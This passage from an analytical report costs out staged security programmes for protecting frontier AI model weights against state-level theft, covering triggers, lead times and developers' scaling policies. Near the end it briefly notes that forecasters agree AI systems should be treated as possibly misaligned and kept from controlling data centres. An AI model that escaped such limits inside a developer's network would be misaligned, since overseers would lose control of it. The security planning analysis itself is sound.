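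The pilots would be used to test equipment and train staff, and in an emergency they would also house models that turn out, after training, to need protection. For example, a developer might train a model in an ordinary data centre and then find in tests that it could help design a new biological weapon. If a pilot existed, the developer could move the weights there, delete the other copies and keep using the model, instead of having to choose between leaving it where it is and taking it offline.

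The shelter can't recover a copy that a thief took between the end of training and the move. It would also be small. If the model had been running on 20,000 chips and the pilot had 1,000, the developer could serve only about 5% of the former demand. Locking the weights away on disconnected disks would be much cheaper, so the pilot is worth its cost mainly when someone urgently needs to use the model, for example to find a defence against the danger it revealed.

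In May 2025, Thiergart still listed as an open question whether developers could continue running models for users at SL5 at all. RAND is more optimistic in its 2026 design for secure inference data centres, saying they are possible today with proven technology if they have little connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for emergencies and pilots, which is close to Nevo's idea. But it also calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin, so the claim has not yet been tested by building one.

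Thiergart's team is already building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to her profile at MATS, a research training programme. A mock site can reveal practical problems early, but a developer can't move a dangerous model into one unless the site has real protection.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) agrees with Nevo that companies cannot do all of this alone. It argues that only the government has the powers SL5 requires, including counterintelligence support, and suggests that the government share the cost, guarantee purchases or provide common infrastructure. A developer can build a small pilot without such help. The developer would learn a good deal about equipment and procedures, but less about how well the site would resist a foreign intelligence service.

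### The billion-dollar example in stages

As before, there is a 40% chance that the developer will need the programme at the end of year three, and it will learn after one year whether it does. The developer now pays $0.15 billion for the first two stages and holds off on spending the other $0.85 billion until it knows whether it will need the programme.

If the capability is coming, two years of work remain and two years are available, so the protection is ready in time. If it isn't, the developer stops. The expected cost is

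0.15 + 0.4 × 0.85 = $0.49 billion

As before, X is the expected loss from leaving the most dangerous models exposed for one year.

| Plan | If the capability arrives | If it never does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start everything now | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Wait a year | $1 billion + X | Nothing | $0.4 billion + 0.4X |
| Prepare now, decide in a year | $1 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.49 billion |

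Preparing costs less than waiting if X is more than about $0.23 billion, while starting everything now costs less than waiting only if X is more than $1.5 billion. Preparation is therefore the cheapest plan over a wide range of losses, including many too small to justify the whole programme.

If preparation costs k and the chance of arrival is p, preparing beats waiting when

X > k(1 − p)/p

This is the earlier limit, but with the price of preparation instead of the price of the whole programme. At a 5% chance of arrival, the loss has to exceed $2.85 billion to justify preparing, compared with $19 billion to justify starting the whole programme.

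Splitting the work may make it more expensive, because suppliers charge to reserve places and engineers have to return to a design they had put aside. If this adds $0.1 billion to the later stages, the limit rises from $0.23 billion to about $0.33 billion. Preparing would still be cheaper than starting everything now unless the later stages cost more than $2.1 billion, two and a half times the original figure.

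The result holds even if the need is certain to come. Suppose the capability arrives in either year three or year six, and the interest rate is 8%. Waiting costs about $0.85 billion plus 0.4X in today's money. Preparing costs about $0.84 billion, because a programme that needs only two more years can delay its largest payment until the end of year four if the capability is late. The two plans cost almost the same even if the exposed year does no harm, and any real risk of theft favours preparing. However, the calculation assumes that the designs and agreements are still good after four years, which is optimistic for chips.

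### What a short activation time is worth

Once a developer has finished its slow work, the chance of being late depends only on the time left. The table uses the constant yearly chance of arrival from the earlier forecasts.

| Median arrival | Three years left | Eighteen months left | Six months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | 75% | 50% | 21% |
| Mid-2030 (Lifland) | 45% | 26% | 9% |
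| 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 9% | 4% | 1.5% |

The last column applies only to a developer that has finished preparing and still has no dangerous model. If preparation begins in January 2027 and takes two and a half years, the chance that the capability arrives before it ends is 69% on Kokotajlo's median, 39% on Lifland's and 7% on the panel's. A developer that prepares for two and a half years and then activates at once is exactly as likely to be late as one that planned a three-year project from the start.

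Splitting the work lets a developer stand ready for years without imposing the restrictions, then respond to a warning that would otherwise come too late. It doesn't make the protection arrive any sooner. A developer that needed six months to activate the protection could only just have responded in the seven months between OpenAI's High and Critical cyber ratings, if it had decided to act within a month. This approach requires settling beforehand what should count as a warning.

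### Preparation that nobody has tested

A developer may believe it is six months from SL5 and discover during activation that it is eighteen months away. On Lifland's median, the extra twelve months raise the chance of being late from 9% to 26%.

Activation can easily run late even if each task is likely to finish on time. Suppose it involves ten tasks, such as issuing new keys, moving the weights and training guards, and each has an independent 90% chance of finishing on time. The chance that all ten do is only 35%. If rehearsals raise each task's chance to 98%, the chance that all ten finish on time rises to 82%.

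Unreliable preparation also changes the best plan in the $1 billion example. If there is an even chance that the preparation will save no time, the expected cost of the staged plan rises to $0.49 billion plus 0.2X. If X, the cost of the exposed year, is $3 billion, the total is $1.09 billion, which is more than the cost of starting everything now. A developer facing losses of that size should rely on staging only if it has good evidence that its preparation works.

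The pilot could provide that evidence. The developer could time how long one team and a less sensitive model take to move in, then have the team work there for several weeks under the full restrictions. It should repeat the exercise after any major change in equipment or staff, since an activation time measured in 2027 may be wrong by 2029.

### Suppliers that do not hold capacity

Under a staged plan, a developer asks suppliers to hold a place for a project it may never build, and busy suppliers have little reason to agree. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, has reportedly sold out its production until after 2030, according to the Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones*. A developer whose secure site depends on a new gas plant could finish its drawings, get all its permits and still wait years for electricity.

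A letter expressing interest in turbines or chips won't secure a place in the delivery queue in such a market. The agreement should set a delivery date and a price, and make the supplier pay if it sells the developer's place to someone else. This will cost the developer a fee or a deposit. The developer can reduce its loss by ordering equipment it could also use in its ordinary data centres, or by securing the right to sell its place to another buyer.

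Special security features are harder to reserve because they have no other market. A chip maker may refuse to change a design for one customer that hasn't promised to buy. Several developers could place a joint order, or the government could guarantee a minimum purchase, as *AI Security Priorities* suggests. If losing its place in the schedule adds a year to construction, the developer in the $1 billion example again needs three years and has gained nothing from its $0.15 billion.

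### Staff who cannot work under the new rules

The developer can't use a finished site until enough people are cleared to enter it. Suppose activation requires the developer to screen 500 people, and its interviewers can handle 20 a week. Screening would take 25 weeks, almost the full six months, leaving almost no time to replace anyone who fails or refuses. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows provisional access during screening, with extra safeguards, but relying on it for hundreds of people would weaken protection just when the developer most needs it.

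Foreign employees are the largest uncertainty. US officials have floated barring them from frontier models altogether, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, though industry opposition kept the ban out of an executive order in June 2026. That month, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. That help could remove one of the main obstacles to SL5, but a ban could take away people a developer cannot replace within six months.

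Before starting full construction, the developer can test this by asking volunteers from its most important teams to go through the screening. If a third of them cannot reach the highest level, the developer still has about two years to train other people or redesign the jobs so that those engineers can work outside the enclaves.

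## Choosing triggers and keeping to them

A developer that splits its security programme into stages has to decide what will start each one. If it leaves this to its managers at the time, they will be weighing a large bill and slower research against a threat they cannot see, perhaps weeks before an important release. The alternative is a trigger, an observable event, fixed in advance, that starts the next stage of spending. A usable trigger meets four conditions:

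- someone can observe it, preferably someone outside the teams it would slow down;
- it fires at least one remaining lead time before the need date;
- a named person has to act when it fires;
- the board has already approved the money for the next stage.

The last two conditions also affect timing. If the board needs four months to find the money, the lead time is four months longer than the engineers think.

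### Why the dangerous capability is too late a trigger

Suppose a developer has finished its designs and secured a site, so two years of work remain. It plans to start building when tests show that one of its models can automate AI research. If that model arrives in January 2030, the site opens in January 2032, and the model is exposed for two years. The exposure is still two years if the model arrives in 2028 or 2035. If the trigger is the dangerous capability itself, the security will be late by the whole remaining lead time, however accurate the developer's forecast was.

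In practice the delay would be longer. If the developer tests its models every six months, it could miss the capability for almost that long, and its board might take another two months to act. To have the site ready in January 2030, the developer needs a trigger that fires by about May 2027.

### How early to set a threshold

One solution is to use a lower score on the same test. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks of length H, and that this length doubles every d months. With L months of work remaining, the trigger should be at

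H / 2^(L/d)

The table assumes that the dangerous length is 2,000 hours, about one person's working year.

| Work remaining | Trigger if length doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 707 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 2 years | 31 hours | 125 hours |
| 3 years | 4 hours | 31 hours |

An error about the trend barely changes the trigger for a developer with six months of security work left, but changes it eightfold for one with three years left. In May 2026, METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3.1 hours (at 80% reliability). A developer with three years of work ahead should therefore have started by that summer on the faster trend, but could have waited more than a year longer on the slower one.

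Nobody can measure the six-month trigger yet. AISI's longest hacking task, for example, takes an expert 12 hours. A developer that wants a threshold of several hundred hours has to build the test first.

Anthropic once had a rule of this kind. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, called for a sixfold buffer in effective computing power between the models the company tested and a dangerous threshold. If effective computing power grows fifteenfold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about eight months. That is enough time for a six-month activation if the tests are frequent, but far too little to construct a building.

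Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it didn't think the science of testing was mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. In the same revision it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The longer interval allows better tests, but it could also delay the discovery of a dangerous model by three months.

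### Which signals to use

| Signal | Strength | Weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test scores | Measure the danger fairly directly | Give short notice, and the tests run out of hard tasks | Activation |
| Automation of the developer's own research | Close to the capability that would make theft most damaging | Hard to measure, and the developer holds the data | Activation |
| Intelligence warnings | Reveal what attackers are doing | May come late or never | Bringing any stage forward |
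| Calendar dates | Need no measurement, and anyone can see when one is missed | Rest on a forecast that may be wrong | Design, site and construction |

Research automation is already a practical example. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually deep access to the company's data and staff. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the rate of progress. The range extends well below and well above that threshold, so the measurement alone cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

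The developer should therefore decide beforehand whether the trigger fires when the top of the range passes 2 or only when the bottom does. The top has already passed 2, and by the time the bottom does, the true rate may be much higher. For a security project, the top is the better choice, because the developer needs the warning before the danger is certain.

Outsiders would have trouble checking such a trigger. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. That concern is reasonable, and a developer can address it by letting an outside evaluator announce that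 the trigger has been met without publishing the evidence.

Intelligence warnings are less dependable. When American agencies publicly described the Chinese distillation campaigns in September 2026, they said the campaigns had been running since at least late 2024. Agencies may warn companies privately much sooner, but a developer can't rely on that. It should bring a stage forward if it receives a warning, but never postpone one because it hasn't.

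Calendar dates suit the slow stages. A developer that needs three years to finish the work has to start before most useful test results exist, so it is relying on a forecast even if its official trigger is something else, and it may as well set a date. The safest rule is to start construction on a fixed date or when a test score passes its threshold, whichever comes first. If the board wants to postpone the date, it should have to record what evidence has changed.

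### How strong the evidence should be

A sensitive trigger will sometimes fire when there is no danger. Whether that matters depends on what the next stage costs. Let C be that cost, X the expected loss from a year of exposure, and p the chance that the capability will arrive before a delayed stage could finish. By the earlier rule for when waiting pays, the developer should act when

p > C / (C + X)

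With an expected loss of $3 billion, the $0.75 billion construction stage is worth starting at a probability of 20%. The $0.1 billion activation stage is worth starting at 3% counting only the money spent, but at 27% if activation also slows research, at a loss of $1 billion a year. A developer should therefore include the burden on its researchers when it sets the activation trigger. Otherwise it will switch on the restrictions too readily and then be tempted to ignore the trigger next time.

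### What Anthropic ties to security

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ greatly for the most dangerous capabilities. In the table, ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for the protections it introduced in 2025.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
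|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the research of large, top-tier teams | Ambitious research projects on security, and logs of all critical AI development | Security roughly at SL4, with controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

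Anthropic's policy does not mention SL5. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that stolen weights should give even users backed by top-tier states no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly SL4, which on RAND's scale is not meant to stop those states' top-priority operations. The SL5 Task Force, by contrast, wrote its standard for a developer close to automating its own research.

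The policy also sets no date for reaching SL4, though Anthropic publishes dated goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. It planned to develop an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards by 1 January 2027, and finished in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. For slow security work, the roadmap included a goal of launching what the company calls "moonshot" research projects, which Anthropic completed in April 2026 by selecting two projects and beginning work on them. This is a useful start, but a developer can meet such a goal without getting any closer to a secure building.

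The threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if progress has doubled for reasons that probably relate to automation. Doubling means making two years' worth of progress in one. If normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81.

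In July Anthropic clarified that the second test isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI. This makes sense for detecting runaway acceleration, but it makes the test a poor trigger for security. A stolen model that can do AI research would be just as useful to a thief if Anthropic's progress from other sources had slowed. The policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for weaker protections, and a developer whose security work will take a long time needs thresholds like these.

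The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The officer also oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy sets aside no money for any threshold. An outside firm checks once a year whether the company has followed its procedures, but does not assess whether its decisions were right.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

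Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is more explicit about levels. Version 2.0, from February 2025, recommended SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo criticised this because SL2 would not stop crime syndicates or insiders. The framework recommended higher levels, up to SL4, for automated AI research, but a developer that waits for that capability before starting on SL4 will still be late. Google DeepMind published a third version in September 2025.

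OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. Nevo complained that the 2025 version did not commit the company to any concrete security measures, even for models that would significantly increase the likelihood of biological or chemical terrorism. At the Critical level, that version required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, but did nothing to ensure that the controls would be ready when they were needed. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules.

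### A standard that narrowed just before it applied

Anthropic's experience in 2025 is the best example of a trigger that fired. In October 2024 the company published a plan for its ASL-3 protections, which included approved-software lists for staff computers and a rule that several people must authorise access to weights. It activated the protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had no proof that the model was dangerous, but it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. The measures were ready by then, partly because they were quick to implement and the company had spent at least seven months preparing them.

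Eight days before the activation, Anthropic changed which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. From 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

Anthropic's changelog defends the change on the grounds that the main danger from these weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get one by defeating the safeguards than by theft. On this view, the few employees who could steal the weights made little difference to the risk. The argument is coherent for a model that mainly helps amateurs, but it doesn't apply to one that could automate research for a hostile state.

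The change also dropped the attackers who take the longest to guard against, since stopping recruited employees requires vetting and divided access. A developer can always meet a trigger on time by requiring less protection when it fires. To prevent this, a trigger should name the attackers the new protection must stop, and any later change to that list should require board approval and a published reason.

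### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Under the current text, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

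Two weeks before rewriting the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an older threshold for automated research, but found it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it. The timing shows that a company can drop a firm rule just before the rule becomes expensive to follow, though it doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to escape the threshold.

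Later revisions changed the definition of automated research in April and July, and the definition of novel weapons in May. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on the report, that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had been crossed. A threshold is too unreliable to trigger a construction project when its definition changes twice in four months and its developer and outside evaluators disagree about whether it has been crossed.

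### Pausing when the preparation is not finished

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 came from a trigger set at the dangerous capability itself. When the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it tightened its security and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet the new requirements.

OpenAI gained almost four weeks by acting before it had confirmed the finding. That was enough time to change encryption settings and isolate test environments, but not to vet staff or alter a building. The pause limited the damage from a late trigger, and OpenAI deserves credit for holding back its own work. But a developer that still needed two years of construction would have had to pause for two years to get the same benefit.

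Anthropic acted at an earlier point in November, when it delayed the initial training of its next model from that month to January to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if progress is unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

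A check before training is better timed than one after it, because there are no weights to steal yet. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic used the delay to set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Still, six weeks is short compared with the six to twelve months that RAND allows for reaching SL3. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay, he described the new standard only as higher than the company's existing one, so outsiders cannot tell what would meet it.

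### Why developers want flexibility

Anthropic gives two main reasons for avoiding firm rules. First, it can't say far in advance which tests will reveal a danger or which controls will work, and it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Second, if one careful developer stops while the rest continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

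Critics reply that this leaves the developer to judge itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic both promises a good argument for safety and decides what counts as one. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the loss of the unilateral commitment to slow or stop among his complaints about the company. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made, including delaying Mythos. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

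The November delay supports Amodei to some extent, because Anthropic held back its next model even though its policy did not clearly require it to and its rivals had not promised to do the same. But a planner can't infer from one good decision what the company would do if it needed to delay for two years.

Neither of Anthropic's reasons justifies leaving out dates for preparation that takes a long time. A developer does not fall behind its competitors by designing a secure site and agreeing on features with a chip maker, because its researchers work as before. Uncertainty about the right controls is a reason to keep the design easy to change. The competition argument is much stronger against a promise to stop training, so a developer could reasonably stay flexible about stopping while setting fixed dates for design and site work.

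### What outside rules require

No outside rule yet sets when a developer must start hardening its security against state-level attackers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest. Developers that sign it must define their own risk tiers, describe the protections each tier needs, and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached. They must also state which attackers their security is meant to stop. The estimate is the kind of forecast that a calendar trigger needs, but developers still choose the starting date themselves.

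American rules are looser. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. Security for buildings, the supply chain and personnel has the longest lead times, but according to the law firm Wiley Rein, NIST's voluntary draft guidance leaves those areas to a related initiative.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes going further, with a law that would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A developer without a secure site would lose the use of its best model, so it would have a financial reason to start building the site years earlier, although the law would not start any construction by itself.

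How well a rule works depends on enforcement. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that successful ones need capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance and ways to enforce it. If any of these is weak, fewer companies comply and security gaps are more common.

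For AI, Mitch and colleagues judge that standards set by law would achieve the most security and compliance, at the highest cost to industry. They rate self-regulation low on both. Under legal standards, inspectors could demand corrections, impose rising penalties or suspend operations, and government specialists could test the defences. The ratings are judgements about regimes that do not exist yet, but they fit the record of voluntary commitments so far.

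A developer can copy some of this without waiting for a law. It could put the money for the next stage in a separate account, give an outside evaluator the authority to declare that a trigger has fired, and require the board to explain publicly if it then decides not to spend the money.

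## Three schedules compared under short, middle and long timelines

Even a well-chosen trigger can fire late. A developer comparing schedules should count that risk alongside the cost of construction and the harm from a theft. It has three main choices:

- build now, committing to the whole programme at once;
- stage the work, paying for the design, the site and a pilot now, and start construction when a trigger fires;
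- wait, and spend nothing until the trigger fires.

This comparison uses the same $1 billion programme, with its three-year lead time and $0.15 billion of preparation in the first year. The dangerous capability arrives at the end of year three with probability p, and otherwise never. Each year that the most dangerous models are exposed causes an expected loss of $2 billion. If the capability is coming, the trigger has an 80% chance of firing after one year and a 20% chance of firing after two. There are no false alarms.

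Building now costs $1 billion whatever happens. A developer that stages the work pays $0.15 billion for preparation. If the capability is coming, it also pays the remaining $0.85 billion and loses an average of $0.4 billion to late triggers. Its expected cost in billions of dollars is therefore 0.15 + 1.25p, where p is the probability that the capability is coming. A developer that waits is a year late even if the trigger fires on time. If the capability is coming, it pays $1 billion, loses $2 billion in the exposed year and loses the same average of $0.4 billion to late triggers, so its expected cost is 3.4p.

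In the table, p is the chance that a three-year project started in January 2027 finishes too late. It is 75% under Kokotajlo's median forecast (short), 45% under Lifland's (middle) and 9% under the Forecasting Research Institute panel's (long). Costs are in billions of dollars.

| View | p | Build now | Stage | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 1.00 | 1.09 | 2.55 |
| Middle | 45% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.53 |
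| Long | 9% | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every input except p is invented for illustration, so the ranking of the schedules matters more than the dollar amounts. Building now is cheapest on the short view, but only by $0.09 billion. Staging is cheapest on the middle and long views, though on the long view it beats waiting by less than $0.05 billion. The most expensive mistake is waiting when the short view is right, which costs $1.55 billion more than building now.

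### Where the cheapest schedule changes

Staging and waiting cost the same when 0.15 + 1.25p = 3.4p, which gives p = 0.15/2.15, or about 7%. Staging and building now cost the same when 0.15 + 1.25p = 1, which gives p = 0.85/1.25, or 68%. Waiting is therefore cheapest below 7%, staging between 7% and 68%, and building now above 68%.

Let k be the cost of preparation, X the loss per exposed year and q the chance that the trigger is a year late, with money in billions and the whole programme still costing 1. The lower break-even point is

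k / (k + X)

and the upper one is

(1 − k) / (1 − k + qX)

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Waiting is cheapest below | Building now is cheapest above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 68% |
| Loss of $1 billion a year | 13% | 81% |
| Loss of $5 billion a year | 3% | 46% |
| Preparation costs $0.05 billion | 2% | 70% |
| Preparation costs $0.3 billion | 13% | 64% |
| Trigger late 10% of the time | 7% | 81% |
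| Trigger late 50% of the time | 7% | 46% |
| Even chance that preparation saves no time | 13% | 38% |

The trigger's reliability doesn't affect the lower point, because staging and waiting depend on the same trigger. It strongly affects the upper one. With a perfect trigger, building now would never be cheaper than staging.

Under the middle timeline, building now is the cheapest schedule if the loss exceeds about $5.2 billion a year. The public's losses could exceed that amount even if the developer's own losses did not.

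The last row weakens the case for staging the most, because staging is not the cheapest schedule there on any of the three views. The developer should build now on the short and middle views and wait on the long one.

### If the capability arrives sooner or later

The forecasts give the chance that the capability arrives by January 2030, but it could arrive well before then, which would leave even a developer that builds now exposed. If each year of exposure costs $2 billion, the average exposure during the three-year project costs about $2.8 billion on the short view, $1.5 billion on the middle view and $0.3 billion on the long view. Within each view, this adds roughly the same amount to every schedule, so it hardly changes their order.

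On the short view, though, this unavoidable loss is larger than the difference between building now and waiting. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 Task Force, also thinks that on the current path AI research will probably be automated before anyone reaches SL5. A developer that holds the short view should therefore think at least as hard about the years before the site opens as about the site.

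The assumption that the need may never come favours staging and waiting. The results change if the capability arrives in year six whenever it doesn't arrive in year three, and the interest rate is 8%. A developer that stages the work can then start construction by the end of year four, even if the trigger hasn't fired. In today's money, building now is cheapest when the chance of arrival in year three is above about 40%, instead of 68%. On the middle view, the two options cost nearly the same, with staging at $1.03 billion and building now at $1 billion. On the long view, staging is still cheaper, at $0.83 billion.

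### Budgets for 2027 to 2030

The budgets below are for a developer that starts in January 2027 and spends evenly within each stage. They use the same costs for the four stages as before and assume that no trigger fires before 2031.

| Year | Short view | Middle view | Long view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.15 billion for design, site and pilot, with binding contracts for construction | $0.15 billion for design, site and pilot | $0.05 billion for design and supplier agreements |
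| 2028 | $0.50 billion for construction | Upkeep of designs and supplier places | Upkeep of designs |
| 2029 | $0.25 billion for construction, $0.10 billion for activation | The same, plus rehearsals at the pilot | The same |
| 2030 | Running costs of a working site | The same, unless the board's latest date for construction has come | The same, with a fresh decision about the site |

The short and middle views lead to the same spending in 2027, but the developer signs different contracts. On the short view, it orders the buildings and chips without the right to cancel, because it expects to need them and doesn't want to rely on a trigger. On the middle view, it pays to hold its places in the queue and keeps the right to cancel. Even the short-view site doesn't open until January 2030, just after the 2028 or 2029 target in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

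On the long view, the developer can also postpone the site and the pilot. Suppose it pays only for the first stage, which shortens the remaining work from three years to two and a half. If the trigger then fires on time, the developer is exposed for half a year, and its expected cost is

0.05 + 2.35p

At 9% this comes to $0.26 billion, the same as paying for both stages. The design alone is the cheapest plan when p is between about 5% and 9%. Below 5%, the developer should wait, and above 9%, it should pay for the site as well. The panel's forecast gives 9% by the simple formula and about 5% after the earlier corrections. So the design roughly pays for itself even at the lower figure, but the site may not.

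A developer that expects a long timeline therefore defers land, the pilot, construction, chip purchases and the screening of most staff, but not the agreements on chip features.

### What to fund under every view

Some evidence from ordinary cybersecurity suggests that a few measures are worth buying even when the estimates are poor. *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (Fielder, König and colleagues, 2017) used a model to choose the best mix of ten security controls against 13 types of vulnerability at five budget levels. It then made the inputs, such as how well each control works, uncertain by up to 25%. The best mix changed, but at every budget except the smallest, the average expected damage changed by no more than two points on a 100-point scale. One control was in every best mix, and a handful provided most of the protection.

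The test was small, and a 25% error is mild compared with a disagreement between 9% and 75%. It also says nothing about timing. But it supports buying the core of a security programme before settling arguments about the rest. For an AI developer, that core would include:

- SL3, with tight limits on access to the weights and logs kept for many years;
- the design of the secure site and agreements on chip features;
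- better tests for the trigger;
- a map of the company's suppliers, down to individual components, showing where it depends on a single source;
- a clear way for employees to tell the government about threats or approaches from spies.

The last two are adapted from Nevo, who wants the government to lead them. He notes that each action in his programme would be useful on its own. A developer can begin with its own suppliers and staff.

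Better tests would make a staged plan cheaper by reducing the chance of a late trigger. Cutting that chance from 20% to 10% saves $90 million on the middle view and $18 million on the long one. On the short view, it lowers the cost of staging to $0.94 billion, less than the cost of building now.

People with very different timelines agree on part of such a list. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brought together forecasters who expected AI to match top humans at virtually everything in the 2030s and researchers who expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In 2025, both groups supported independent audits and stronger whistleblower protection. They also agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not let current systems control data centres. Every budget should therefore include limits on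 what a developer's own models can do inside its network.

### Averaging over the forecasts

A developer may have no idea which of the three views is right. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasts, concludes that none seems especially reliable and that together they neither establish nor rule out an early arrival. A natural response is to weight each view and choose the schedule with the lowest average cost.

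With equal weights on the three views, p averages 43%, and staging costs $0.69 billion, compared with $1 billion for building now and $1.46 billion for waiting. Building now becomes cheapest only if the short view gets more than about 77% of the weight, even when the middle view gets all the rest. Waiting isn't cheapest under any weights, because p would have to be below 7%, and it is 9% even under the long view.

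The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and practised forecasters underestimated AI's progress on three earlier benchmarks. That is a reason to give the long view less than a third of the weight, though the benchmarks tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading, so they are only indirect evidence about an AGI date. Halving the panel's weight and sharing the rest equally between the other two views raises the average p to just over 50%, and staging is still cheapest.

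Dated predictions can help a developer later adjust the weight it gives each timeline. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median answer was 2028 among practised forecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. If a model passes that mark in 2027, all three medians will have been too late.

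However, the next few years may not show a developer which view is right. At a workshop in July 2025, several people who later co-wrote the Asterisk essay looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects a long timeline, rejects this kind of averaging. It argues that nobody has the similar past events or the precise model needed to calculate AI risks, so the probabilities are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. It also warns against compromise between worldviews, because a measure that helps in one future may do harm in another. It favours measures that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

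The criticism is fair, but the developer still has to decide, and any start date it chooses implies some view of the odds. The break-even points simplify that decision, because the developer only has to judge whether p is above 68%, below 7% or in between. Staging also differs from the kind of compromise the essay criticises. Half a secure building would protect nothing, but a finished design is useful if the developer builds next year and costs little if it never builds.

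### Minimising the worst regret

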